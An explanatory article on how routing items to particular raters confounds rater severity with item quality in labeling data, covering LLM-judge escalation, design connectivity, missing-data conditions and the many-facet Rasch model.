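# Confounding between item difficulty and annotator identity in routed labeling pipelines

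## What routed labeling is and how it mixes rater with item

Machine-learning systems learn from labeled data. Each thing to be labeled is called an item, such as an X-ray, a sentence, or a question with one or two chatbot answers. A rater examines the item and labels it with a category, a score, or a choice between two answers. Raters can be physicians, crowd workers paid by the task, employees of a contracting firm, or other AI models.

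Many labeling pipelines route items to raters instead of assigning them at random. Routing is any rule or habit that lets an item's features influence who labels it. For example, a pipeline may send hard items to specialists and easy ones to cheaper raters, split the work by subject, or let raters choose their items. Routing is often sensible, but it mixes the effects of rater and item. If the specialists' scores are lower than the crowd workers' scores, the specialists may be stricter, their items may be worse, or both. Statisticians call this confounding: two causes vary together in the data, so nobody can tell their effects apart.

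### Raters differ, and so do items

Severity is a rater's constant tendency to give lower ratings than others would give the same items. Accuracy is how well a rater's labels track the true state of the items. A strict teacher who takes a point off every essay is severe but may still rank the essays correctly. A tired teacher who grades half the essays at random is inaccurate without being especially severe. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, a 2024 paper on combining the labels of many raters, cites an example involving trained professionals. Dentists who read X-rays for tooth decay agreed poorly and differed systematically in the labels they tended to give.

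An item's quality is its level of the property that the rating should measure. If the rating is for correctness, an answer that states the right dose of a medicine has higher quality than one that states ten times the dose. An item's difficulty is how likely competent raters are to misjudge it or disagree about it. A long proof with one possible gap on its fourth page is difficult to rate, whether or not the proof is sound. A terrible answer can be very easy to rate, but people can easily confuse quality with difficulty because hard questions tend to get worse answers.

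Developers of chatbots use labels of this kind to train a reward model, which scores answers and then guides the training of the chatbot itself. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, set out the usual recipe. It starts from preference pairs: a prompt x, two answers y₁ and y₂, and a label saying which is better. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and the recipe assumes that raters prefer the first answer with probability

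P(y₁ preferred) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the model to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. A later stage trains the chatbot toward answers with a high r. If raters gave scores instead of choices, developers can fit r to the scores directly. In both cases the model's inputs are the prompt and the answers. The formula has no term for the rater, so any effect of a rater's habits on a label is treated as evidence about the answer.

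### How items reach raters

The most deliberate kind of routing uses a difficulty predictor, a model that scores items before anyone labels them. For example, *AnchorScore* (2026) ranks image classes by difficulty and uses the ranking to divide the work between CLIP, a lightweight model that matches pictures with text, and a large multimodal model. On the TeacherBehavior dataset, with 56.5% of the images going to the large model, the combination reached 55.7% accuracy, compared with 45.0% when the same share was sent there at random. These figures use the large model's expected accuracy for each class, not its labels on individual images. Because a program computes the score that decides the route, a team can store it beside the label with almost no extra effort.

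Expert tiers route items more coarsely. In 2023, Google began building a team of "super raters" with advanced degrees in particular fields, according to *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025). An item typically goes to such a tier because of its topic or because a coordinator thinks it needs someone who knows the field. The organization knows which tier each rater belongs to, but the dataset may not record the tier for each label.

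A large buyer may also contract with different firms for whole subjects or languages. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), one vendor supplied raters for general, science and code items and another for multilingual ones. An item's subject or language then reveals which firm labeled it. Firms can differ in how they work. People interviewed for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) described vendors who interpreted the rules inconsistently, and datasets that lacked information about how the labeling was done.

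In escalation after disagreement, two or three raters label an item, and someone else steps in if their labels differ. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, counts 48 that settle disagreements by simple majority, 27 that bring in additional raters from outside the original pool, and eight that hold a meeting. An outside rater who labels only disputed items will look unreliable compared with the original pool for that reason alone. The first labels show which items were escalated, but most of the surveyed datasets merge them into a single label, which removes that information unless the original labels are also kept.

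Routing can also happen unplanned, when a coordinator cuts a folder of files into blocks and gives each rater one, so that the order of the folder decides who labels what. This does no harm if the files have been shuffled, but if they are sorted by hospital, date or source, each rater gets a different kind of item. *QuMAB* (2025), which models the behavior of individual raters, gives examples of how short the runs can be: about 200 consecutive labels per rater in CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 images, around 46 in a music dataset, and around eight in QUBIQ, a collection of medical images. A release preserves the blocks only if it includes rater IDs and the original file order.

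In some chatbot projects, raters also supply the items. Each rater types a prompt, receives two answers and picks the better one. A physician's items may then be mostly about medicine, and no other rater labels them. The routing depends on each rater's interests and patience, and a rater ID on every label is a complete record of it.

Skipping is a milder form of the same thing. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* reported that GlobalLogic contractors rating Google's Gemini chatbot could once skip a prompt far outside their expertise, such as a niche cardiology question for someone with no scientific background. From December 2024, the instructions, which Android Authority quotes, were to "not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge" and to rate the parts they understood. Labels from before and after that month come from different mixtures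 of raters on the hard prompts, and this change would be detectable only with a date on each label or a log of the skips.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the reported details of 2,667 labeling tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing, published between 2018 and 2025. The papers stated how raters were recruited for 90.4% of the tasks and what expertise they had for 86.5%, but reported on the availability of guidelines for only 34.1% and on training for 18.7%. The audit expects ten details for every task, including the number of raters and their pay, but not how items were allocated to raters. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers with experience of labeling projects, and found that teams treat many of their decisions as defaults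 and leave them out of what they publish. A reader may well learn that experts took part but not which items they labeled.

### Sending hard items to experts

Pipelines route items because good raters are scarce. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers, and seven said limits on cost or time kept them from using human experts regularly. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), on labeling in e-commerce, describes settings where human labels are scarce but "strategically valuable". An hour of expert time improves labels more on items that a crowd worker would get wrong than on items that anyone would get right.

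*Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (Yang, Tar and colleagues, 2019) is an early test of this idea. It used 4,741 abstracts of medical trials in which crowd workers had marked the words that describe the participants, interventions and outcomes, plus another 191 abstracts that both crowd workers and medical experts had marked.

The study measured a sentence's difficulty by how poorly crowd workers' marks matched experts' marks. For each sentence, the team counted how often each group had marked each word and correlated the two lists of counts. A lower correlation meant a harder sentence. A sentence that only one group had marked counted as maximally hard, and one that nobody had marked as maximally easy. "A prospective study in 80 patients was carried out" is an easy sentence by this measure, while hard sentences tend to have tangled structure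 and a lot of jargon. The main corpus had no expert marks, so the team repeatedly trained a tagging model on nine tenths of it and used the model's predictions for the remaining tenth in place of expert marks. On the 191 abstracts, where the team could check this substitute, the resulting difficulty scores correlated with the real ones at 0.57 to 0.71.

A second model, which combined a general-purpose sentence encoder with a network trained for the task, then predicted the difficulty score from the text of a sentence. Its predictions correlated with the scores at 0.55 for participants, 0.60 for interventions and 0.62 for outcomes. That is accurate enough to be useful, but it still puts many sentences in the wrong difficulty group.

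The team tested routing only on interventions. They ranked abstracts by how many very hard sentences each contained, then took the top 1,000 and another 1,000 at random. They paid five people with advanced medical training $3,000 in total to relabel both sets, with one expert per abstract. A tagger trained only on crowd labels had an F1 score of 65.25 (F1 combines the share of the right words that the tagger finds with the share of its marks that are right). F1 rose to 68.34 with expert labels on the 1,000 random abstracts and crowd labels on the rest, and to 70.33 with expert labels on the 1,000 hardest instead. Expert labels on only the 600 hardest raised it to 68.1, nearly as much as expert labels on the 1,000 random abstracts.

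Because crowd workers had already labeled every abstract, Yang and colleagues could compare both kinds of rater on the same items. They also trained taggers on each set of 1,000 abstracts alone:

| F1 of a tagger trained on | Expert labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|
| the 1,000 hardest abstracts | 66.72 | 58.45 |
| 1,000 random abstracts | 67.04 | 60.52 |

For the hardest abstracts, a tagger trained on expert labels scores 8.27 points higher than one trained on crowd labels. If experts had labeled only the hardest abstracts and crowd workers only the random ones, the only available comparison would be 66.72 against 60.52, a gap of 6.20. The gap would be 2.07 points smaller because, even when the crowd labels both sets, a tagger scores that much lower with the hardest abstracts than with the random ones. Routing would therefore have understated the benefit of expert labels. These scores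 measure the labels only indirectly, through the trained taggers, but the same arithmetic applies when labels are measured directly.

The difficulty score depends on how badly crowd workers did on a sentence, but a term that crowd workers get wrong may be routine for a physician. On interventions, agreement was 0.68 among experts and 0.43 among crowd workers. The score also measures more than disagreement, since its correlation with agreement among raters was only 0.30 to 0.34. Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018), in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, instead measured difficulty by combining the raters' agreement, a model's certainty and the time that labeling took. They also intended the opposite use for a difficulty predictor, which was to drop hard tweets before anyone spent money on them.

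### Escalation to a stronger judge

In newer pipelines, both tiers are often models. A cheap model labels every item, and a stronger language model judges the items on which the first had low confidence. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, built such a chain and used a small set of human labels to set the confidence thresholds so that agreement with humans stays above a chosen level with high probability. Xu and colleagues used a reward model as the first stage and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as the second. On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 preference pairs, accuracy rose from 87.3% with no escalation to 90.6% when they escalated the most uncertain 24% of pairs. Escalating the same number at random gave 88.2%.

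*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) tests a system built on JEV, a hosted model that returns a verdict with a probability for each possible label and writes no text. JEV judges each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and the system averages the probabilities. If the larger average is at least 0.9, the verdict stands. Otherwise the pair goes to OpenAI's GPT-6, which judges it without access to JEV's output. The team set the threshold beforehand on 96 other pairs. On 1,610 new pairs, the system escalated 31.5% and judged 93.4% of all pairs correctly, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone. Its fee was 41% of GPT-6's.

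Comparing the two judges from the finished labels alone is misleading, though. Li and colleagues also had both judges label a pool of 4,850 benchmark items and calculated how the same threshold would have divided them. JEV was right on 94.7% of the items it would have kept, and GPT-6 was right on 75.0% of those it would have received. A dataset with only the final verdicts and the judges' names would therefore make the cheap model look almost 20 points better than the expensive one. Yet GPT-6 scored 94.4% on the items JEV would have kept, and it beat JEV by 75.0% to 67.7% on the escalated ones. The 20-point gap comes from the difference in the items each judge would have received. In this system, JEV gives a verdict and a confidence for every item before any escalation, so the full record exists, but it has to be saved.

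Routing by difficulty does not always help, either. Li and colleagues sorted items by how many of 13 other judges got them wrong. Where at least ten of the 13 failed, JEV and GPT-6 both scored 9.6%, so escalation did not improve accuracy, though many of the benchmark's own labels there are questionable. The stronger judge helped most on items of middling difficulty, leading by 15.3 points where six to nine of the others erred. *The Differential Reasoning Router* similarly concludes from earlier work that a router should estimate how much extra effort will gain rather than assume that harder items deserve more of it. Routing also achieves little when the first judge is rarely confident. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the cheap judge's confidence was so low that the rule escalated between 92% and 100% of the items, depending on the benchmark.

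### Two raters and a gap of two points

In all the comparisons so far, both raters had labeled some of the same items, which let us separate differences between raters from differences between items. Most routed data lack this overlap. For example, a pipeline might have two raters score chatbot answers from 1 to 7, but send rater A only answers to easy questions and rater B only answers to hard ones. A's scores might average 6.0 and B's 4.0.

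Suppose that each average is simply the mean quality of the items minus the severity of the rater. Write q for quality and s for severity:

6.0 = q(easy) − s(A)
4.0 = q(hard) − s(B)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

2.0 = [q(easy) − q(hard)] + [s(B) − s(A)].

The labels supply one number, and the right-hand side has two unknown gaps that only need to add up to it. Here are some of the ways they can:

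| Easy items better than hard items by | B harsher than A by | Gap in the averages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 |

The averages fit every row equally well, and every value in between. In the first row, the items differ by 2 and the raters are equally strict. In the fourth, the items are equally good and B is harsher by 2. People tend to forget the possibility in the last row, that B is the more generous rater and the answers to hard questions deserve even lower scores than B gave them.

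Whether to adjust B's scores depends on which row is true. If the first row is true, B's scores are fine, and adding 2 points to them would make bad answers look good. If the fourth is true, leaving them alone penalizes every answer to a hard question because B rated it. The choice also affects the raters. Harvey and colleagues describe an earlier study in which managers blamed raters for items with low agreement and refused to pay large numbers of raters, though disagreement on that scale more likely meant that the instructions were ambiguous or that the items held too little information.

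Collecting more ratings along the same routes would not rule out any of the rows. A thousand more scores from A on easy items and a thousand from B on hard ones would only make the two averages more precise. Ruling out rows requires different information, such as scores from both raters on some of the same items.

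## When labels can separate the rater from the item

Scores from both raters on the same items help because a rater carries the same severity from item to item, while an item keeps the same quality whoever rates it. The simplest model of a rating writes this as

y(i, r) = q(i) − s(r) + e(i, r).

Here y(i, r) is the score that rater r gives item i, q and s are quality and severity as before, and e(i, r) is noise, which averages zero and covers everything else that affected the score. The model is additive, so a severe rater takes the same number of points off every item, good or bad.

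In 1940, R. A. Fisher worked out how to fit such a model for trials of crop treatments. MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2015), in *Calibration with confidence*, apply it to panels that judge grant proposals or student work, where no assessor has time to read everything. Their program searches for the qualities and severities that minimize the sum of squared differences between actual and predicted scores. Sometimes only one set of values achieves this minimum, but in many routed datasets infinitely many sets do.

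### Moving a constant from items to raters

In a nested design, each rater or group of raters has its own items. *Rasch Measurement in Language Education Part 7* (Sick, 2013) discusses a speech contest organized this way. The 51 students spoke in three rooms, each with its own panel of three teachers, and the three students with the highest scores won prizes.

Take any set of qualities and severities that fits the scores from this contest. Now add a constant c to the quality of every speech in room 3, and add the same c to the severity of every judge in room 3. The predicted score of any speech there becomes

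(q + c) − (s + c) = q − s,

which is what it was before. The predictions for the other two rooms haven't changed either, because no judge from room 3 scored anyone there. The new values therefore fit exactly as well as the old ones, for any c. With a large positive c, the three best speakers are all from room 3. With a large negative c, none of them is.

We can compare speeches within a room, because c cancels when we subtract one speech's value from another's, but awarding the prizes required comparing speeches across rooms, which we can't do.

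Even if every judge had heard every speech, we could still add one constant to all the qualities and all the severities without changing the predicted scores. This is harmless because it moves every item by the same amount, and analysts remove the constant by convention. MacKay and colleagues make the raters' biases sum to zero. *Branching Fixed Effects* (2025), which applies the same mathematics to the wages of workers who change firms, describes the common practice of setting one firm's effect to zero. A second free constant would be a problem because it would make some comparisons between items arbitrary.

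### Raters and items as a graph

We can count the free constants by drawing a dot for every rater and item, and a line between the rater and the item for every label. Two dots belong to the same component if a path of lines connects them. The speech contest has three components, one per room.

Each component leaves exactly one constant free. Suppose there is no noise and rater A's severity is zero. A's scores then give the quality of every item A rated. If another rater also scored one of those items, the difference between their scores gives that rater's severity, which in turn gives the quality of that rater's other items. Repeating this along the lines gives every severity and quality in the component. The calculation can't cross into another component, so each component needs its own starting value, which the labels don't determine. MacKay and colleagues prove the general result with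 matrix algebra.

Raters A and B don't need to share an item if A shares one with C and C shares another with B. A design is connected if such a chain links every pair of raters.

Connectivity depends only on who labels what, so a team can check it before labeling starts. *Ridge Estimation of High Dimensional Two-Way Fixed Effect Regression* (2026) places this check before any estimation and suggests Tarjan's algorithm, a standard method for finding the components of a graph. *Subset connectedness*, a page in Winsteps' manual for the rating-analysis program Facets, recommends filling the planned design with dummy scores and running Facets on them.

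Connected data can also become disconnected when an analyst uses only part of them. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* analyzed 142,030 marks from a clinical examination for physicians in the UK and found that they formed a single component. The researchers also tried three combinations of three sittings, and each was connected, but the eighth and ninth sittings alone split into 19 components. Marks from a single station were also disconnected. A labeling team that analyzes only last month's labels, or only one subject, can disconnect its data in the same way.

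### The two-rater example, solved

In the earlier example, rater A's scores on easy items averaged 6.0 and rater B's scores on hard items averaged 4.0. Suppose that A now also scores a random sample of B's hard items and averages 4.5 on them, while B's average on that sample is still 4.0. We have a third equation:

6.0 = q(easy) − s(A)
4.5 = q(hard) − s(A)
4.0 = q(hard) − s(B)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives q(easy) − q(hard) = 1.5. Subtracting the third from the second gives s(B) − s(A) = 0.5. The two-point gap can therefore be split in only one way, with the easy items better by 1.5 and B harsher by 0.5. To put B's scores on A's scale, we add half a point to each.

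It matters that A scored some of the same items as B, because if A had scored different hard items, we would also have to assume that those were as good as B's. If a coordinator gave A the easiest of the hard items, that assumption would be false and no one would notice.

These three averages can't test the additive model, which has three unknowns (the two qualities and B's severity, with A's set to zero) and so would fit any three averages perfectly. A test needs a fourth average, from B scoring some of A's easy items. The model predicts that this average will be 6.0 − 0.5 = 5.5.

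| Average score | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Rater B | 5.5 if the model is right | 4.0 |

Suppose B's average on the easy items is 6.0 instead, over so many items that noise can't explain the difference. B is then as strict as A on easy items and half a point stricter on hard ones. This is a rater-by-type interaction, which means a rater's severity, accuracy or taste changes with the type of item. MacKay and colleagues acknowledge that real assessors may behave this way. Some may be more generous, or tougher, on topics they feel sure about, and some may use a narrower range of the scale than others.

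An interaction is easier to find than to correct for. Easy items score 1.5 points higher than hard ones with rater A and 2.0 points higher with rater B. The first figure is right if A applies the same standard to both types, and the second is right if B does, but perhaps neither does. If a rater's severity depends on the type of item, the graph needs two dots for that rater, one for each type. Lines from the easy items then lead only to the easy dots, so the graph splits into an easy half and a hard half, and the labels don't determine the constant between them. We can still compare the raters within each type, but to compare easy items with hard ones, we need something from outside the labels, such as items whose quality we already know.

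Patterson (2013), in *Examining the Impact of Examinee-Selected Constructed Response Items*, describes a suspected interaction. Gee found in 1987 that students who wrote on unpopular essay topics scored higher on average, and thought raters had tired of the popular topics and marked them more harshly. But the students had picked their own topics, so stronger students may have preferred unusual ones.

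### Why one shared item is not enough

If A and B share only one item, the design is connected and the severity gap has a unique estimate, which is A's score on that item minus B's. The other labels don't affect this estimate. When only A scored an item, the item's quality is unknown, so the model can fit A's score at any level of severity by adjusting its estimate of that quality.

The estimate therefore includes the noise from two single scores. If each score has a standard deviation of σ, their difference has a standard deviation of σ√2. With σ = 1 on the seven-point scale, a 95% interval for B's extra severity is about ±2.8 points, which is too wide to detect a gap of 0.5. With n shared items, the standard deviation falls to σ√(2/n).

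Chains make this worse because each link adds its own noise. If a chain of eight links, each with one shared item, connects A and B, the standard deviation of the estimated gap is 4σ.

Jochmans and Weidner (2016), in *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data*, measure how thinly a whole graph hangs together. Their main measure, λ₂, is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of a matrix built from the graph's links. It comes close to zero when removing a few links would break the graph in two. For equal, independent noise, they show that the variance of one estimated effect is at most roughly

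(σ²/d) × (1 + 1/(λ₂h)),

where d counts the links at that dot and h is a kind of average of the links at its neighbors. The usual large-sample formula has only the first part, σ²/d. It works when λ₂h is large and can be far too optimistic when λ₂h is small.

One test of this used data on 11,945 elementary school teachers in North Carolina. Teachers correspond to raters and pupils to items, so two teachers are linked if they taught the same pupil. The graph was only weakly connected (λ₂ = 0.0039). In a simple model with equal noise, the usual standard errors were on average about 40% smaller than the true standard deviations. The estimated teacher effects also varied more than the real effects, because noise adds to the spread. A thinly linked labeling project has the same problem, and its raters will look more different from each other than they are.

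MacKay and colleagues studied a grant panel in which eleven assessors scored 43 proposals, two assessors to each, and the top ten received funding. (The researchers altered the data to protect confidentiality but kept their statistical properties.) Correcting for the assessors' estimated biases replaced four of the ten proposals that won under plain averaging. However, the corrected scores had an uncertainty of about 8 points, and only the top three proposals had a reasonably certain place among the ten. A formal comparison of the models didn't clearly favor the correction over plain averaging. The researchers concluded that the panel needed a better design in the first place.

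Categorical labels can also fail when A approves every shared item and B rejects every one. B is clearly stricter, but the labels put no upper limit on how much stricter. In *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, Linacre (2013) describes taking ten years to notice a similar gap in Olympic figure-skating scores. All nine judges had scored all 80 performances, but every judge gave the top five 58 or 59 out of 60, and no judge gave any of the others more than 58. Under the Rasch model, a standard model for scores in categories, the top five are better than the rest by an amount that the scores can't determine.

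### When an analyst can ignore the routing

A connected design makes it possible to separate the rater from the item, but some methods still get the separation wrong, depending on how the items reached the raters. Labels a rater never gave are missing data, and routing determines which labels are missing. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and missing data*, worked out when an analyst can leave such a process out of the model.

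Methods based on the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under the model, can ignore how items were routed if two conditions hold. First, the labels must be missing at random, which means that, given everything we observed, the chance that a label is missing doesn't depend on what the label would have been. Second, the parameters that govern the routing must be separate from the ones we want to estimate. Routing that meets both conditions is called ignorable. Despite the name "missing at random", the routing doesn't have to be random. A fixed rule that sends every item with a first score below 5 to a second rater can satisfy the first condition, as long as the first scores are in the dataset.

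Most of the work on this comes from educational testing, where students often answer different questions. In labeling terms, the student is the item, the student's ability is the item's quality, the test question is the rater, and the question's difficulty is the rater's severity. A hard question lowers a student's result just as a severe rater lowers an item's score. Mislevy and Wu (1996), in *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, examined the main reasons why answers are missing, including targeted tests, adaptive tests, time limits and students' own choices, and asked whether each is ignorable.

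Researchers in educational testing mostly use two estimators. Conditional maximum likelihood compares students only with others who took the same questions and got the same total score. This removes each student's ability from the calculation, so the method doesn't have to assume how ability is distributed. Least squares with a separate quality for every item also makes no assumption about how quality is distributed. Marginal maximum likelihood assumes that abilities follow some distribution, usually a bell curve, and estimates that distribution along with the question difficulties.

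For a connected design, they fare as follows:

| What decides the route | A separate quality for each item (conditional likelihood, least squares) | One quality distribution for all items (marginal likelihood) | One quality distribution per route (marginal likelihood) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recorded feature, such as the topic | Works | Biased if quality differs by route | Works |
| Earlier labels, all kept | Biased | Works | Biased |
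| Quality that someone noticed but didn't record | Works | Biased | Works |
| A rater's unrecorded reaction to the particular item | Biased | Biased | Biased |

"Works" for marginal likelihood also assumes that the distribution has roughly the right shape.

### Routing on recorded features

A pipeline might send medical questions to physicians and everything else to crowd workers, and store the topic with each label. The equivalent in education is targeted testing, where students in higher grades might get a harder test.

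Eggen and Verhelst (2011), in *Item calibration in incomplete testing designs*, simulated two groups of 1,000 students whose average abilities were −1 and +1. There were nine questions. The weaker group took the first six and the stronger group the last six, so three questions linked the groups. Here are the results for the easiest and the hardest question:

| Estimated difficulty | Easiest question | Hardest question |
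|---|---|---|
| True value | −2.00 | 2.00 |
| Marginal likelihood, one ability curve | −1.52 | 1.48 |
| Marginal likelihood, one curve per group | −1.98 | 2.00 |
| Conditional likelihood | −1.98 | 1.99 |

A single curve treats the two groups as samples from the same population, which pulls their estimated abilities together. The missing difference shows up in the estimated difficulty of the questions instead. In a labeling project, a lenient rater who sees only poor items would appear harsher than they are. Giving each group its own curve removes the bias, but the analyst has to know which group each item belongs to. Eggen and Verhelst remark that people often get this wrong in practice, although the standard programs can handle several groups.

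### Routing on earlier labels

Escalation is like multistage testing, where students who do badly on a first set of questions get an easier second set. Adaptive tests adjust the difficulty after every question.

Comparing two raters on their shared items can give the wrong answer. Suppose A and B are equally severe, but A scores every item and B scores only the items that A put below 5. Item quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and each score has noise of the same size. On the escalated items, A's scores will average about 3.87 and B's about 4.44, so A wrongly appears 0.56 points harsher. The gap arises because some items fell below 5 only when A's noise was negative, while B's noise on those items averages zero.

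Using A's scores on the items that B never saw helps, but adding more escalated items doesn't. Among the escalated items, B's score rises by half a point on average for each point of A's. A's average over all the items is 5, which is 1.13 above A's average on the escalated ones. B's average on the escalated items is 4.44, so if B had scored everything, we would expect an average of 4.44 + 0.5 × 1.13, or 5.0, the same as A's. Estimation by marginal likelihood makes this kind of adjustment automatically.

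Eggen and Verhelst found the same pattern with simulated test answers. Students' answers to three questions of medium difficulty determined whether they got an easier or a harder second set. Conditional likelihood estimated the difficulty of one easy question as −1.71 and one hard question as 1.67, when the true values were −1.25 and 1.25. When Eggen and Verhelst left the three routing questions out of the conditional estimation, the estimates were nearly right (−1.33 and 1.29). Marginal likelihood doesn't require leaving them out, because routing on observed answers is ignorable for it.

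Glas (1988), in *The Rasch Model and Multistage Testing*, showed that conditional likelihood doesn't lead to solvable equations for multistage designs, while marginal likelihood does. *Conditional statistical inference with multistage testing designs* (2015) later demonstrated a way to base estimates on the conditional likelihood. But an analyst who runs an ordinary conditional program on escalated data will still get biased results.

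Fitting a separate distribution of item quality for each route fixed the bias in targeted testing, but it causes bias here. Items are escalated because their first scores were low, and those scores were low partly by chance. A model that treats the escalated items as an ordinary group with its own average quality counts that bad luck as rater severity.

All of this requires the first labels. In a dataset that keeps only the final ones, the routing is no longer ignorable.

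### Routing on something nobody recorded

Suppose a coordinator skims the answers, sends the ones that look wrong to a strict rater, and keeps no record. Whether the labels can separate the rater from the item then depends on how what the coordinator noticed affects the labels.

If what the coordinator saw affects the labels only through the item's quality, a method that estimates a separate quality for each item can still work, because that quality already reflects what the coordinator saw. The method needs enough items labeled by more than one rater, and noise that is independent of the assignment. Marginal likelihood with a single quality distribution for all items gives wrong estimates, for the same reason as in targeted testing.

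Patterson simulated essay scoring in which each prompt had its own pair of raters, so choosing a prompt also meant choosing the raters. In each of 30 datasets, 5,000 students wrote one essay on a common prompt and another on their choice of two prompts. When students chose at random, the model recovered the raters' characteristics well. When students of above-average ability always took the easier prompt and the others chose at random, the estimates for both prompts and raters had serious errors. The software treated the missing essays as ignorable, as most such programs do whether or not the user has checked that assumption.

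The problem is harder when the unrecorded factor is a rater's reaction to a particular item. A physician might skip the cardiology questions she finds confusing and score the ones she knows well generously. Even if another rater scored the same items, so that the design is connected, we can only use the shared items to estimate her severity on items she chose to keep. Her severity on the skipped ones could be quite different, and no method can recover it from these labels without a further assumption about why she skips.

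Some evidence suggests that people do choose this way. Patterson describes a study by Allen, Holland and Thayer of students who had scores on two essay topics and had said which they preferred. In five of eight samples, preferring a topic was associated with a higher score on it, and in four of the eight it was associated with a lower score on the other topic. The study looked at students choosing topics, but a rater who can skip items makes a similar choice.

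Even good links don't fully determine the missing labels. Bolsinova and Maris (2016), in *Can IRT solve the missing data problem in test equating?*, assumed well-linked tests and a correct model, and asked how one group of students would have scored on a test they never took. There's no exact answer without assuming a shape for the distribution of ability, but the remaining uncertainty was small. In one example with six answered questions, the predicted share of correct answers to a new question could vary by at most 0.006. Wrongly assuming a bell curve can cause a larger error.

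### What software does with disconnected data

Many programs print estimates even for a disconnected design. Facets did so for the speech contest, with a warning that there might be three disjoint subsets. According to the Winsteps manual, the program reports one of infinitely many solutions, "all equally likely". The standard errors and measures of fit are the same whichever solution it prints, so checking them won't reveal the problem. In the manual's example, the 2.34-unit difference between two students in the same subset is real, but what appears as a 0.54-unit difference between two students in different subsets could be any number.

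To get a single answer, an analyst has to add an assumption. In group anchoring, the analyst anchors either the raters, by assuming that groups of raters are equally severe on average, or the items, by assuming that groups of items are equally good on average.

Winsteps' *Subsets.txt* has a small example with made-up names. Avogadro and Brahe rate Anne, Betty and Chris, while Cavendish and Davey rate David, Edward, Fred and George. The first pair's scores average 4.97 and the second pair's 4.53. If we use plain averages and anchor the judges, the scores don't change, and Chris comes fifth of the seven. If we anchor the candidates instead, the second pair of judges must be harsher by 0.44 points. Adding 0.44 to their four candidates' scores puts Chris last.

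Random assignment can justify either assumption, at least for large groups. Randomly assigning items to groups of raters should give each group items of about the same average quality, and randomly assigning raters to groups should give the groups similar average severity. Linacre warns that these constraints are always somewhat arbitrary and will help some of the people being rated and hurt others.

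Both kinds of anchoring are hard to defend in a routed pipeline. Anchoring the items assumes that the answers to hard questions are as good as the answers to easy ones. Anchoring the raters assumes that specialists are no stricter than crowd workers, which is often what the team wants to find out. The manual suggests trying both, which shows how much the results depend on the assumption, but the true difference may lie outside the range between the two estimates. With the original averages of 6.0 and 4.0, anchoring the raters puts the easy items 2 points higher, and anchoring the items gives no difference. If B is the more generous rater, the true difference is more than 2.

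People also anchor groups without calling it that. MacKay and colleagues mention panels that shift each assessor's scores to the same average, which ignores the possibility that some assessors got better proposals. According to Eggen and Verhelst, Glas showed in 1989 that marginal likelihood can produce estimates for a design with no links if we assume that all the students come from one distribution of ability. For A and B, that would mean assuming that easy and hard items share one distribution of quality, and the model would attribute the whole two-point gap to B's severity.

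## Estimating rater severity with the many-facet Rasch model

The additive model subtracts severity in points, which many labels don't allow. A rater who can only approve or reject an answer can't take half a point off, and on a scale from 1 to 7 even the harshest rater can't go below 1. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989, instead subtracts severity on an unbounded scale.

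### From right answers to ratings

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch devised the original model for tests with right and wrong answers. It gives each test taker an ability and each question a difficulty. If P is the probability of a right answer, then

log(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty.

The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds, and its unit is the logit. Zero logits means a probability of 50%, one logit means 73%, two mean 88% and three mean 95%. Each extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.72 but adds less and less to the probability as it approaches 100%. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* compares this to the high jump, where better jumpers have a better chance of clearing higher bars.

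For ratings, the item's quality takes the place of ability, and the rater's severity sets the height of the bar. If raters only approve or reject, the probability P that rater r approves item i follows

log(P / (1 − P)) = q(i) − s(r).

If an item has quality 1.0, a rater of severity 0.5 approves it with log-odds of 0.5, or a 62% chance. A rater of severity −0.5 approves it with log-odds of 1.5, or an 82% chance. For an excellent item of quality 4.0, the same two raters' chances of approval are 97% and 99%. Their severities differ by one logit in both cases, but their approval rates differ by 20 percentage points on the first item and 2 on the second. A constant difference in logits can therefore look like a rater-by-type interaction in percentages.

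### Several criteria and several categories

Raters often score an item on several criteria, such as accuracy and style, and choose from more than two categories. Linacre's model adds a term for each:

log(P(k) / P(k−1)) = q(i) − c(j) − s(r) − t(k).

P(k) is the probability that the rater gives category k, and P(k−1) is the probability that the rater gives the category below it. The strictness c(j) is higher for criteria on which good scores are harder to get. The threshold t(k) is the point at which a rater of zero severity, using a criterion of zero strictness, is equally likely to choose category k or the one below.

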